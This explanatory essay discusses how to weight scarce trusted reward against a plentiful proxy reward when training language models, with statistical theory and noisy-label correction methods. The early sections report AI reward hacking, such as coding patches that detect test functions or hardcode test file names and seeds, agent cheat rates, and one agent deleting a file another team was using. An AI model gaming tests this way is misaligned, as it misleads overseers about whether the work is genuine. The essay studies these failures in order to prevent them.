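# Mixing a small amount of trusted reward into training on a proxy reward

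## What is the problem, and what counts as trusted reward?

Reinforcement learning gives a system's outputs a score, called the reward, and adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Accurately scoring much of the work that developers now want from language models takes a skilled person a lot of time. Developers therefore train on a proxy, a score that is easier to get and roughly tracks the accurate one. The proxy is sometimes wrong, and training tends to reinforce outputs that it scores too highly. One remedy is to keep the proxy for most of the data and mix in a small amount of accurate judgment. How small that amount can be depends partly on statistics and partly on how language models behave under training.

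Suppose a company is training a model to write patches for software bugs. An automatic test suite checks every patch in seconds, while experienced engineers review about two in a hundred and spend half an hour on each. The model is the *policy*, a rule that turns an input (the bug report) into a probability distribution over outputs (the possible patches). The company wants patches that fix the bug and break nothing else, and the *true reward* is a score that would measure exactly that. The test result is a *proxy reward*, which is quick to obtain and plentiful but only approximately right. The engineers' verdicts are the *trusted signal*. They are scarce and slow to produce, but the company believes they fairly reflect what it wants. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that fail to raise the true reward, or that lower it.

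Real test suites often allow this. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to pass the tests for 49 real software bugs without fixing the bugs. For 11 of the 49, it produced a patch that passed but behaved differently from the reference fix. One such patch checked which functions were running and changed its behavior if the test functions were among them. Another set the variables for an encrypted connection only for the exact file names used in the test. Rajan had asked for these exploits, but ordinary training data contain similar patches. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of 873 passing patches from an open coding agent's training data to be wrong fixes, including one that recognized the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of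 a well-known benchmark and found that about one in five "solved" patches from the top 30 agents on its leaderboard was wrong.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined this idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. V(π) is the average true reward that a policy π earns, and Ṽ(π) is its average proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, that is, if Ṽ(π) < Ṽ(π′) while V(π) > V(π′). Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, where each cleaned room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, even though the latter earns more true reward. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two sets of rooms in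 the opposite order to the true reward.

That good result depends on the robot choosing its rooms without randomness. Skalse and colleagues show that when all policies that act with some randomness are allowed, any two rewards are hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies alike. The theorem still applies after mixing in trusted reward, because a weighted sum of test results and expert verdicts will generally still rank some policies differently from the true reward. But the definition is strict, since a single bad step anywhere makes two rewards hackable, whereas a company cares whether training will take that step.

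Recent agents still take such steps, but some do so far more often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the rates for other models: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. Each scenario was repeated only five times, so the margins are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for a model that scored 4.1%). We also can't tell from these rates how much trusted reward went into training any of the models. Prompting matters too. When Vaid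 (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents built on frontier models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round.

### Where the question comes from

Amodei, Olah and colleagues first posed the question in its present form in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They imagined an office-cleaning robot whose real objective was how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training run, so the robot has to learn from signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. They suggested ways to make better use of limited oversight, for instance by consulting the true objective occasionally and an imperfect proxy often.

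Amodei and colleagues proposed *semi-supervised reinforcement learning* as a framework, drawing heavily, they said, on an informal essay by their co-author Paul Christiano. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, but its performance counts on all of them. Those episodes may be a random subset, or the agent may choose them, which Amodei and colleagues thought the more interesting case. The obvious baseline is to learn only from the episodes where the agent sees its reward, which is slow. The challenge is to learn almost as fast and as robustly as if the agent saw its reward on every episode.

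"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes, as part of the answer, that the agent discover proxies for itself and learn when each one holds. The paper suggests that a sparse but reliable reward might then discourage deception. For example, hiding a mess under the rug breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward, so an agent that will still need that reaction as a guide has a reason not to do it. The paper also suggests an experiment with Atari games in which the agent gets a few true rewards and otherwise reads the score off the screen. In a harder version, the agent can alter the displayed score without altering the real one.

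Semi-supervised reinforcement learning differs from the software company's situation because it deals with rewards that are missing on most episodes, while the company's reward is present but sometimes wrong. A missing reward mainly slows learning, whereas a wrong one pushes the policy toward whatever it mistakenly rewards. Early successes with little feedback mostly involved missing rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, but no flawed reward was also training them. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* addressed robots that can measure their reward in only some settings.

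Researchers on noisy labels studied the case where most labels are present but some are wrong. They asked how a few clean examples could improve a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, when it is trained on a large and partly mislabeled dataset. They worked largely separately from the researchers concerned with reward.

### How a test result becomes an update

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR adapts a method that trains a second model to predict what people would prefer and uses its predictions as the reward. It replaces that second model with a function that checks the answer, either by comparing it with a reference answer or by running a test. For an input x and an output y, training maximizes the average of v(x, y) − β·KL. Here v is the checker's score, KL measures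 how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from that of a reference model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. "Verifiable" means only that a program can carry out the check, so even a weak test suite qualifies.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns the scores into changes in the policy. The policy writes a group of G outputs for the same input, and the checker gives them rewards r₁, …, r_G. Each output then receives an *advantage*,

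A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size. Suppose the policy writes eight patches for one bug and two pass, so that the rewards are two ones and six zeros. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, which gives each passing patch an advantage of +1.73 and each failing patch −0.58. If only one of the eight passes, its advantage is +2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a general account of these methods, points out this side effect: questions with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers have a small standard deviation and so produce larger advantages. For the company this is awkward, since on a hard bug, where honest attempts mostly fail, a lone exploit gets a bigger push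 than it would on an easy one.

Current training follows this pattern. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a coding model that earns reward only if every hidden test passes. Training computes advantages relative to the group.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A grader can reject a good output (a false negative) or accept a bad one (a false positive). In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) combine both error rates into Youden's index (J), the grader's rate of rewarding good outputs minus its rate of rewarding bad ones. But an overall rate doesn't show how the errors are spread, which matters a good deal.

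Suppose that correct patches always pass and that one wrong patch in ten passes too. If the errors are *random noise*, each grading is a fresh draw, as with a flaky test whose result depends on how busy the server is. A wrong patch for any bug then earns 0.1 on average and a correct one earns 1, and more sampling makes the difference clearer. *Question-dependent noise* can have the same overall error rate with all the errors on one bug in ten, so that wrong patches always pass for that bug and never pass for the other nine. Right and wrong patches for that bug then earn the same reward, however often the policy tries.

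Test suites mostly err in this second way, because a fixed set of tests gives the same program the same result each time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models with GRPO on short Python exercises, graded by about three tests each, and used a much larger set of tests to identify the wrong programs that passed. These programs appeared at about the same rate from the first steps of training through step 400, and the untrained models had already been writing them. The policy was therefore rewarded for a persistent error but showed no sign of learning to seek it out. Zhang limits the claim to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and that length of training.

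*Exploitable error* is the kind that training pushes the policy toward. Exploits that get high reward become more common, so the grader's error rate rises during training even though the grader hasn't changed. Rajan found something similar by changing which model wrote the patches. On the same 49 bugs and with the same prompt, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 57.8%, against 22.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. An error rate measured on one policy's outputs may therefore be a poor guide to the error rate for the next policy, or for the same policy a thousand updates later. Skalse and colleagues describe the typical course, in which true and proxy reward rise together for a while, and then the true reward collapses as the proxy keeps rising.

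The categories overlap. An exploit is usually question-dependent, because it relies on a gap in particular tests, and a harmless persistent error can become an exploit once the policy is capable enough to find it. In practice, the categories differ in whether the error grows under training.

### What earns a signal the name "trusted"

Whether a reward counts as trusted depends on the proxy it is compared with. In Zhang's experiment, the larger test suite, with roughly a hundred tests per exercise, was the standard for judging the smaller one. The larger suite would itself be a proxy if it were compared with the judgment of an engineer who knows what the program is for.

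A trusted signal does not have to come from a person, but a language model's opinion is a poor substitute for a check that can be run. Rajan had a model write new tests to block known exploits and a model judge decide whether each test worked. Even after a filter removed the tests that failed on the reference fix, the judge was wrong on 38% of the verdicts that Rajan could settle by running the code. Reference fixes also have faults. In 15 of the cases that Rajan's reviewer cleared as harmless, the agent's patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did. Two model reviewers agreed 79% of the time on whether the same disputed patches were wrong, and no person labeled any of the patches.

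A trusted signal can be imperfect and still be useful, but it needs to be right on the outputs where the proxy fails. If the proxy is whether the tests pass, an engineer who skims a patch and checks that they pass adds almost nothing, because that review repeats the proxy's mistakes and costs more.

### How many verdicts, and how much each one counts

"Two percent trusted reward" can mean two different things. The *trusted fraction* (f) is the share of outputs that the trusted signal grades. The *mixture weight* (α) is the weight of the proxy data in the training objective, which leaves 1 − α for the trusted data:

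objective = α × (average over proxy-graded outputs) + (1 − α) × (average over trusted outputs).

Suppose the policy writes 1,000 patches and the engineers review 20 of them, replacing the test results on those 20 with their own verdicts. Then f is 0.02, and if every patch counts equally, α is 0.98. The company could instead set α to 0.5, which would leave f at 0.02 but make each reviewed patch count 49 times as much as an unreviewed one. Or it could pay for 200 reviews and keep α at 0.98. The reviews would then have the same total weight as in the first case, but their average would be less noisy because it would rest on ten times as many verdicts. Two teams that both report using 2% trusted reward, one with success and the other with failure, may therefore have run quite different experiments.

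Under GRPO, the effect of a verdict also depends on the other outputs in its group. In the earlier example, two of eight patches passed the tests, so both get an advantage of +1.73 on the test results alone, even if one is an exploit. If an engineer rejects the exploit, its advantage drops to −0.38 and the genuine patch's rises to +2.65. That one verdict changes all eight advantages. But if the exploit was the only patch that passed, rejecting it leaves all eight rewards at zero. The group then has no differences to learn from, so the update doesn't make the exploit less likely.

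## How heavily should scarce trusted data count against abundant proxy data?

The company that reviews 20 patches out of 1,000 can leave α at 0.98, set it to 0.5, or choose any other value between 0 and 1. Statisticians have worked out the best choice for simpler problems that combine a few accurate examples with many slightly wrong ones. For the simplest of these, estimating an average, an exact formula gives the best α.

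### Averaging two sources

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, consider the problem of estimating d numbers, which form a vector θ. Each trusted example is a reading of all d numbers, with random noise of variance 1 added to each. A proxy example is the same kind of noisy reading, but of a different vector, θˢ. The squared distance between the two vectors is the *proxy bias*, B = ‖θˢ − θ‖². This is the error that remains after training on unlimited proxy data alone, because the average of the proxy examples converges to θˢ, not θ.

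With n trusted and m proxy examples, the learner's estimate is

estimate = (1 − α) × (average of the trusted examples) + α × (average of the proxy examples).

Its error is the expected squared distance from θ, which has a bias part and a variance part. The bias comes from aiming at the wrong place. The estimate centers on a point that lies a fraction α of the way from θ to θˢ, which contributes α²B. The variance comes from having finitely many noisy readings. An average of n readings has variance 1/n in each of the d numbers, or d/n in total, and multiplying the average by 1 − α multiplies its variance by (1 − α)². The proxy average contributes α²d/m in the same way. The two sets of noise are independent, so the parts add up:

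error = α²B + (α²/m + (1 − α)²/n) d.

Extra proxy data shrinks only the α²d/m term, and extra trusted data shrinks only the (1 − α)²d/n term. The α²B term falls only if the learner lowers α. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) derives the same pair of variance terms for a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, trained on two weighted datasets, so the squared weights aren't specific to averages.

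Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best weight:

α* = (d/n) / (B + d/m + d/n).

The numerator, d/n, is the error from using the trusted data alone, and B + d/m is the error from using the proxy data alone. The proxy's best weight is therefore the trusted-only error divided by the sum of the two errors.

With d = 10, n = 100 and m = 10,000, about 1% of the examples are trusted. The table compares five ways of combining the trusted and proxy data, first for a fairly good proxy (B = 0.05) and then for one with ten times the bias.

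| Combination | Weight on proxy (α) | Error, B = 0.05 | Error, B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted data alone | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Equal weight to each source | 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.150 |
| Simple pooling (every example counts equally) | 0.99 | 0.050 | 0.491 |
| Proxy data alone | 1 | 0.051 | 0.501 |
| Best weight | 0.66 or 0.17 | 0.034 | 0.083 |

With the better proxy, pooling gives almost the same error as using the proxy data alone, because only 100 of the roughly 10,000 examples are trusted. The best weighting cuts the error by a third. It gives the trusted 1% of the data about 34% of the weight, so each trusted example counts about 51 times as much as a proxy example. With the worse proxy, the best weight on the proxy data falls to about 17%, and the error is only 17% lower than with trusted data alone.

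The figure of 51 comes from dividing the weight per trusted example, (1 − α*)/n, by the weight per proxy example, α*/m, which gives 1 + mB/d. How much a trusted example should count relative to a proxy example therefore depends on how many proxy examples there are and how biased they are, but not on the number of trusted examples.

Suppose that ten numbers describe what the software company's policy has to learn, with n = 20 and m = 980. If B is 0.5, each verdict should count 50 times as much as a test result, which is almost exactly the weighting that α = 0.5 gives. If B is 0.05, each verdict should count only about six times as much, and the best α is 0.89. Setting α to 0.5 would then give an error of 0.140, against 0.058 for leaving it at 0.98. The company can't tell which setting is better without some idea of B.

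The formula also limits how much proxy data can help. At the best weight, 1/error = n/d + 1/(B + d/m), so the proxy data lower the error as much as d/(B + d/m) extra trusted examples would. As the number of proxy examples, m, grows, this value approaches d/B, which is 200 trusted examples for the better proxy and 20 for the worse one. With 10,000 examples, the better proxy is already worth 196 trusted ones. Anyone dividing an oversight budget faces this limit, however little the proxy data cost.

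### Two ways to make the error worse

As α rises from 0 to 1, the error first falls because the proxy data reduce the noise, then rises as their bias outweighs that benefit. Using a weight α instead of the best weight α* adds (α − α*)² × (B + d/m + d/n) to the error. For the better proxy, any weight from 0.56 to 0.76 gives an error within 0.0015 of the minimum, so an approximate choice is good enough.

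Large mistakes can make mixing in the proxy worse than using trusted data alone. Because the curve is symmetric around α*, mixing helps only when α is below 2α*, which is about 0.33 for the worse proxy. If a learner believes that B is 0.05 and sets α to 0.66, but B is really 0.5, the error is 0.231, more than twice the error from ignoring the proxy.

The error can also rise as proxy data accumulate, if the learner simply pools everything. Pooling fixes α at m/(n + m), so each new proxy example takes weight away from the trusted ones. The pooled error is

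(m/(n + m))² B + d/(n + m),

and it eventually rises with m whenever B is larger than d/(2n), which is 0.05 in the example. With B at 0.5, the error falls from 0.100 to 0.095 as the first 11 proxy examples come in. It is back at 0.100 after 25, reaches 0.175 after 100, and approaches 0.5 after that. A learner who recalculates α* as the data grow never has this problem, since the error at the best weight always falls as m rises.

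Image researchers who add synthetic images to a small set of real ones see the same pattern. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) reports that models counting canola branches had an average error of 1.069 when trained on real images alone and 0.988 with seven synthetic images per real one. Results changed little up to 18 synthetic images per real one, but beyond about 22 the models did worse than with real images alone.

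In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025) trained a model to mark lesions in brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. They used 100 real scans and added between a quarter and eight times as many synthetic ones. Adding more real scans always helped, but synthetic scans helped only up to about two per real scan, and beyond that made the model worse. This U-shaped error curve became sharper when they made the synthetic scans less realistic by stopping the image generator early.

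The best ratio predicted by the paper's theory depends on the variance of the data. The original prediction of 1.958 looks strikingly accurate, but rescaling the images to unit variance, a routine step, changed it to 0.12. A theory can therefore get the shape of the curve right and still predict the ratio at its minimum poorly. Shidani and colleagues list the sensitivity to variance as a limitation.

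### Why even a poor proxy can help

At the best weight, the error is

(B + d/m) / (B + d/m + d/n) × d/n.

The fraction in front is always below 1, so the result always beats trusted data alone, however large B is. This holds even if the proxy data describe something unrelated to the task. Jain and his co-authors trace this surprising fact to *Stein's paradox*, a classical result about estimating several averages at once. With three or more averages, a statistician can lower the expected total error by moving the observed averages a carefully chosen distance toward any fixed point.

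The reason is that noise tends to move observations away from any fixed point. If the true vector is at squared distance B from the point, the average of n noisy readings is at an expected squared distance of B + d/n. The observed average is therefore typically too far from the point, and moving it slightly closer corrects for this. In the mixing problem, the point is the proxy average.

The benefit shrinks quickly as the proxy gets worse. With B at 50 and the other numbers as before, α* is 0.002 and the error drops by about 0.2%. Any weight above 0.004 increases the error. Unrelated data can help in principle, but a learner would need to know B very well to benefit from it. When d is at least 3, Stein's method uses the data to set the amount of pull. For trained models, Jain and colleagues recommend trying several weights and keeping the one that does best on held-out trusted examples.

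### From averages to trained models

Most models don't learn by averaging, and their errors usually fall more slowly than 1/n. Jain and his co-authors therefore propose a more general formula, a *scaling law*, which predicts the error from the amounts of data. Let T(n) be the error after training on n trusted examples alone, measured above the lowest error achievable. Let P(m) be the part of the proxy-only error that more proxy data would remove. Then

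error above the minimum ≈ α²B + [α² P(m)^(1/β) + (1 − α)² T(n)^(1/β)]^β.

T(n) shrinks roughly as n^(−β), so the exponent β describes how quickly more data helps. For averages, β is 1, T(n) is d/n and P(m) is d/m, which recovers the earlier formula. To use the law, a developer trains a few models on trusted data alone and a few on proxy data alone, fits the two curves, and finds the α that minimizes the predicted error. The same calculation shows how much another batch of proxy data would help.

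They tested the law on several kinds of data. In one experiment, models had to judge whether IMDB movie reviews were positive, with Rotten Tomatoes movie reviews or Goodreads book reviews as the proxy data. For a simple linear classifier, the fitted β was 0.27, which means that halving the avoidable error takes about 13 times as much trusted data. The lowest achievable error was 0.101. Unlimited Rotten Tomatoes reviews would leave the error 0.148 above that, and unlimited Goodreads reviews would leave it 0.101 above. The Goodreads reviews were thus the less biased proxy, even though the Rotten Tomatoes reviews were also about movies.

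The image experiment is closer to training on an automatic grader. The trusted data were labeled pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and the proxy data were pictures from CIFAR-100, whose categories are different. A network trained on 10,000 of the CIFAR-10 pictures supplied the proxy labels by assigning each CIFAR-100 picture to one of the ten categories. The law still predicted the error of the mixtures well, with a fitted B of 0.199 and β of 0.404.

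Across these experiments, a well-chosen weight beat using either source alone and also beat pooling, which sometimes got worse as proxy data grew. But choosing the weight also took trusted data. The researchers set aside 10,000 labeled IMDB reviews for validation in the movie-review experiment. If a company with 20 verdicts held out five to choose the weight, its choice would mostly reflect chance. The law is also only an approximation. It assumes the same exponent for both sources, although the fits often gave different ones, and it differed somewhat from the exact answer in a regression problem where the researchers could calculate one.

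### When to ignore the cheap source

An older result seems to contradict the claim that a proxy always helps. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied a classifier with many labeled examples from one setting and few from the setting where its accuracy counts, such as a spam filter that has to adapt to a new user. They proved an upper bound on its error. Their α is the weight on the trusted data, so the version below swaps it to match the notation used here, and it leaves out constants and logarithms. The classifier's error exceeds that of the best available classifier by at most about

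2√( d((1 − α)²/n + α²/m) ) + 2αA.

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the classifier could fit. The first term is the square root of the variance from the averaging problem. The quantity A measures the mismatch between the two sources and corresponds to the bias. It has two main components. One is the largest difference between the settings in how often a pair of classifiers of the chosen type disagrees. A learner can estimate this from unlabeled examples. The other, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier achieves in both settings.

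Once n reaches d/A², the bound is lowest at α = 0, and the learner should ignore the proxy even with infinite proxy data. In an example from Ben-David and his co-authors, d is 1,601 and A is 0.715, so the cutoff is about 3,130 trusted examples.

The bound disagrees with Jain's formula because bias enters the two differently. In the averaging problem, the bias term is α²B, so a small weight adds very little error. At α = 0.01, the term is one ten-thousandth of B. In the bound, the term is αA, so even a very small weight adds error in proportion to its size. The bound has to hold in the worst case, when the sampling error and the bias have the same sign. Averaged over random noise, they cancel as often as they reinforce each other. The cutoff is therefore where the proxy stops improving the guarantee, though the actual error may keep falling past it.

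Ben-David and colleagues checked the pattern on Amazon reviews, using a classifier that judged clothing reviews with the help of reviews of books, DVDs, electronics or kitchenware. The measured error followed roughly the same U shape as the bound. With more trusted reviews, the best weight shifted toward them, and more distant product types gave higher errors. The bound's numerical values were useless at this scale, since the estimated distance alone was above one half for books and DVDs.

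This method has a more serious gap when applied to a proxy reward, because it treats λ as negligible. That was reasonable in the clothing experiment, which estimated the mismatch from unlabeled reviews, because "terrible" means much the same in a review of a shirt or a toaster. The software company's tests and engineers grade the same kinds of patches, so the inputs match and all of the mismatch is in λ. If the tests and the engineers disagree on 10% of patches, λ is at least 0.1, because any classifier must disagree with one or the other on each of those patches. The company needs trusted verdicts to measure that disagreement, since unlabeled patches contain no information about it.

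### Mixing real and synthetic data

The same question returned when developers began training models on text and images that other models had produced. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality *model collapse*. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analyzed linear regression in which a share p of the N training examples has labels from a slightly wrong rule. When N is large compared with the number of parameters d, the error is approximately

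σ²d/N + p²c²,

where σ² is the noise in the labels and c² measures how wrong the rule is. This is the pooling formula again, with p in place of α and c² in place of B. If p stays fixed while the dataset grows, the first term vanishes and the second remains as a floor.

As the researchers stress, as little as 1% of synthetic data can stop a larger dataset from helping. But at 1% the error floor is one ten-thousandth of c², which matters only when other sources of error are nearly gone. At a synthetic share of 99%, the floor is 98% of c². In experiments on handwritten digits, the error leveled off as the synthetic share grew. With a small language model trained on children's stories, synthetic stories slowed the improvement, and the researchers expected a plateau that they had not yet observed.

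Dohmatob and colleagues also tested Jain's weighting and concluded that it doesn't prevent collapse. With 10,000 real examples and 100 parameters, the best weight on the synthetic data was close to zero. This is consistent with Jain's formula, in which α* goes to zero as n grows. The two groups disagree mainly about which situation matters. Biased data eventually stops helping if real data keeps growing without limit, but the best weight on the proxy stays well above zero if trusted data stays scarce, as it does for a company that depends on expert review.

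Another option is to change the order of training. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, compared training on a shuffled mixture with training first on synthetic data and then on real data. The mixture left an error floor proportional to p², as before. The two-stage schedule left no floor, because the synthetic data affected only the starting point of the second stage, and enough real data removed that effect.

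When real data is scarce, training on it only partly erases the proxy's influence, so the schedule works much like a mixture weight. In the averaging problem, suppose a learner starts from the proxy average and moves a fraction γ of the way toward each trusted example in turn. After n examples, the proxy's remaining weight is (1 − γ)ⁿ. With 100 examples and γ = 0.004, that weight is 0.67, close to the best weight for the better proxy. A larger γ would give the proxy too little weight, and a smaller one would keep too much of its bias. Li and Zou show that in their setting, the synthetic stage helps exactly when starting from its result leaves less error than starting from the original point, after the same updates on real data.

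A second training stage on trusted data can also overfit if there are fewer trusted examples than parameters. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) proposes using the trusted examples to choose which proxy examples to train on. In its regression model, the trusted data are too few to learn the answer directly but enough to pick out a useful subset of the proxy data.

Results from large language models match the theory less closely. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of web text and synthetic text. When the synthetic text was web pages rephrased by another model, the best share of it settled at about 30%. At larger data budgets, a mixture with one third rephrased text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. When the synthetic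 text was textbooks that a model wrote from scratch, the best share was often below 5% in the smaller runs, and a mixture with 67% textbooks did worse than web text alone.

Kang and colleagues extrapolated that nearly every mixture would eventually reach a lower loss than web text alone, which the theory of a fixed floor seems to rule out. The likely explanation is that the web text wasn't trusted data. Real data can be an inaccurate sample of what the developer wants, and here the web text came from an unfiltered crawl, while the researchers measured the loss on a different collection, which included Wikipedia articles. If so, both the web text and the data mixed with it were biased, and mixing two biased sources can cancel some of the bias of each.

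Other research covers repeated rounds, in which each new model trains on fresh real data and the previous model's output. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) shows that with equal amounts of each, the best weight on the real data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. This follows from the averaging formula if B is replaced by the previous model's error, which settles at 0.618 d/n at the best weight. With m = n, α* is then 1/(0.618 + 1 + 1), or 0.382, which leaves 0.618 for the real data. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) finds the same number for a type of regression with more parameters than examples, and a best real-data weight of at least one half in every setting it covers.

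In these repeated rounds, the bias changes during training but stabilizes because fresh real data keep correcting it. Everywhere else in this theory, B is constant because the proxy examples are drawn at random from a fixed source that doesn't depend on the learner. Under reinforcement learning, exploitable errors can make B grow as the policy changes. A weight of 0.66 that was right at the start of training could then become badly wrong.

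## What can a small trusted dataset do for a classifier trained on noisy labels?

In the averaging problem, the learner added the trusted examples to the mixture and chose how much they should count. Researchers who train classifiers on noisy labels have found two other uses for trusted examples. A learner can use them to estimate how the noisy labels err and then correct for it, or to decide which noisy labels to rely on. Similarly, the software company could add the engineers' verdicts on its 20 reviewed patches to the 980 test results, use them to estimate how often bad patches pass the tests, or use them to identify test results that it should ignore or overturn.

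The two newer uses can get more out of each verdict because one verdict can change how the learner treats hundreds of test results. How much the company needs these uses depends on the kind of error in the tests.

### What random errors cost

Suppose that each label in a yes-or-no task is wrong with probability η, whatever the input. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced this model in 1988, and Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a short proof that such noise doesn't change which classifier looks best. A classifier with true error rate R disagrees with a noisy label in two cases. Either the classifier is wrong and the label is right, which has probability (1 − η)R, or the classifier is right and the label is wrong, which has probability η(1 − R). Adding the two gives

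measured error = η + (1 − 2η)R.

As long as η is below one half, a classifier with a lower true error also has a lower measured error, but the gap between classifiers shrinks as η grows. If two classifiers have true error rates of 10% and 20%, their measured rates are 26% and 32% at η = 0.2, and 42% and 44% at η = 0.4.

Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap one fifth as wide takes 25 times as many. In general, random noise multiplies the number of examples needed by about 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 2.8 at η = 0.2 and 25 at η = 0.4. If the company's test results had random errors at these rates, 980 of them would be about as informative as 353 accurate labels at η = 0.2 and 39 at η = 0.4. Even at the higher error rate, the tests would carry more information than the 20 verdicts.

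The rule fails for systematic errors. Suppose the labels are always wrong on one tenth of the inputs and always right on the rest. A perfect classifier disagrees with 10% of the labels, while one that copies the mistakes disagrees with none, so more data makes training more likely to favor the one that copies the mistakes. With η = 0.1, the formula wrongly suggests that about 1.6 times as many examples would make up for the errors. The correct classifier fits the labels best only if they are right more than half the time on every input, not just on average. A test suite with a gap breaks this condition on every bug where a bad patch reliably passes.

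Diochnos also covers an adversary who can choose the inputs as well as the labels. This adversary can prevent any learner from guaranteeing an error below ε by controlling only a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples, or one in 11 when ε is 10%. Suppose one kind of input makes up 10% of the honest data, and the adversary replaces one example in 11 with that input and the wrong label. The honest examples of that input are then also one in 11 of the total, so the learner gets both labels for it equally often. A few trusted labels for that input would break the tie, but more data corrupted in the same way would not.

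### Estimating how the labels err

*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise* (Hendrycks, Mazeika et al., 2018) proposes *Gold Loss Correction*, which uses trusted ("gold") labels to measure the errors in untrusted ones. The method first trains a network on the untrusted data to predict the untrusted labels, including the wrong ones. It then runs this network on the trusted examples and averages the predictions within each true class. These averages form a *corruption matrix*, which gives the chance that an example of each true class receives each untrusted label.

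Suppose the engineers have judged four patches good and four bad. For the good ones, the network predicts that the tests will pass with probability 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90, an average of 0.9. For the bad ones, it predicts 0.30, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.40, an average of 0.4. The corruption matrix is

| True class | Tests pass | Tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| Good patch | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Bad patch | 0.4 | 0.6 |

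The learner now trains a second network to predict whether a patch is really good. If this network gives a patch probability p of being good, the matrix converts that into a chance of passing:

0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p.

Training compares this number, rather than p, with the test result. So if patches of a certain kind pass half the time, the second network learns that p is 0.2, while an ordinary network trained on the test results would learn 0.5. For the eight trusted patches, training compares p directly with the engineers' verdict, without using the matrix.

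The 0.5 that multiplies p is Youden's index for the tests, 0.9 − 0.4. If it were zero, good and bad patches would pass equally often and the test results would be useless. A negative index is less of a problem, because we can reverse the labels if we know they are usually backwards. Errors in the matrix carry over to the second network. If the trusted patches had given 0.3 instead of 0.4 for bad patches, the network would have learned 0.33 instead of 0.2.

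Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method by corrupting the labels of standard datasets at eleven strengths, from 0% to 100%. *Uniform* noise replaces a label with one drawn at random from all the classes, and *flip* noise changes it to one particular other class. The table shows percentage error, averaged over the eleven strengths. Pooling applies no correction.

| Data and noise | Pooling, 5% trusted | Correction, 5% trusted | Correction, 10% trusted | Correction, 25% trusted |
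|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, uniform | 31.9 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 images, flip | 53.3 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100 images, uniform | 48.8 | 42.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-100 images, flip | 62.1 | 27.1 | 25.8 | 24.7 |
| IMDB movie reviews, flip | 49.2 | 25.2 | 22.0 | 18.5 |

Pooling made almost no use of the trusted labels. On CIFAR-10 with flip noise, raising the trusted fraction from 5% to 25% lowered the error from pooling only from 53.3% to 52.7%, while training on the trusted 25% alone gave an error of 17.4%. With the correction, a trusted fraction of 5% was enough for nearly all of the gain. On CIFAR-100 with uniform noise, results kept improving up to 25%. The correction matrix for CIFAR-100 has 100 rows to estimate, and a trusted fraction of 5% provides only about 25 images per row, compared with 250 for CIFAR-10.

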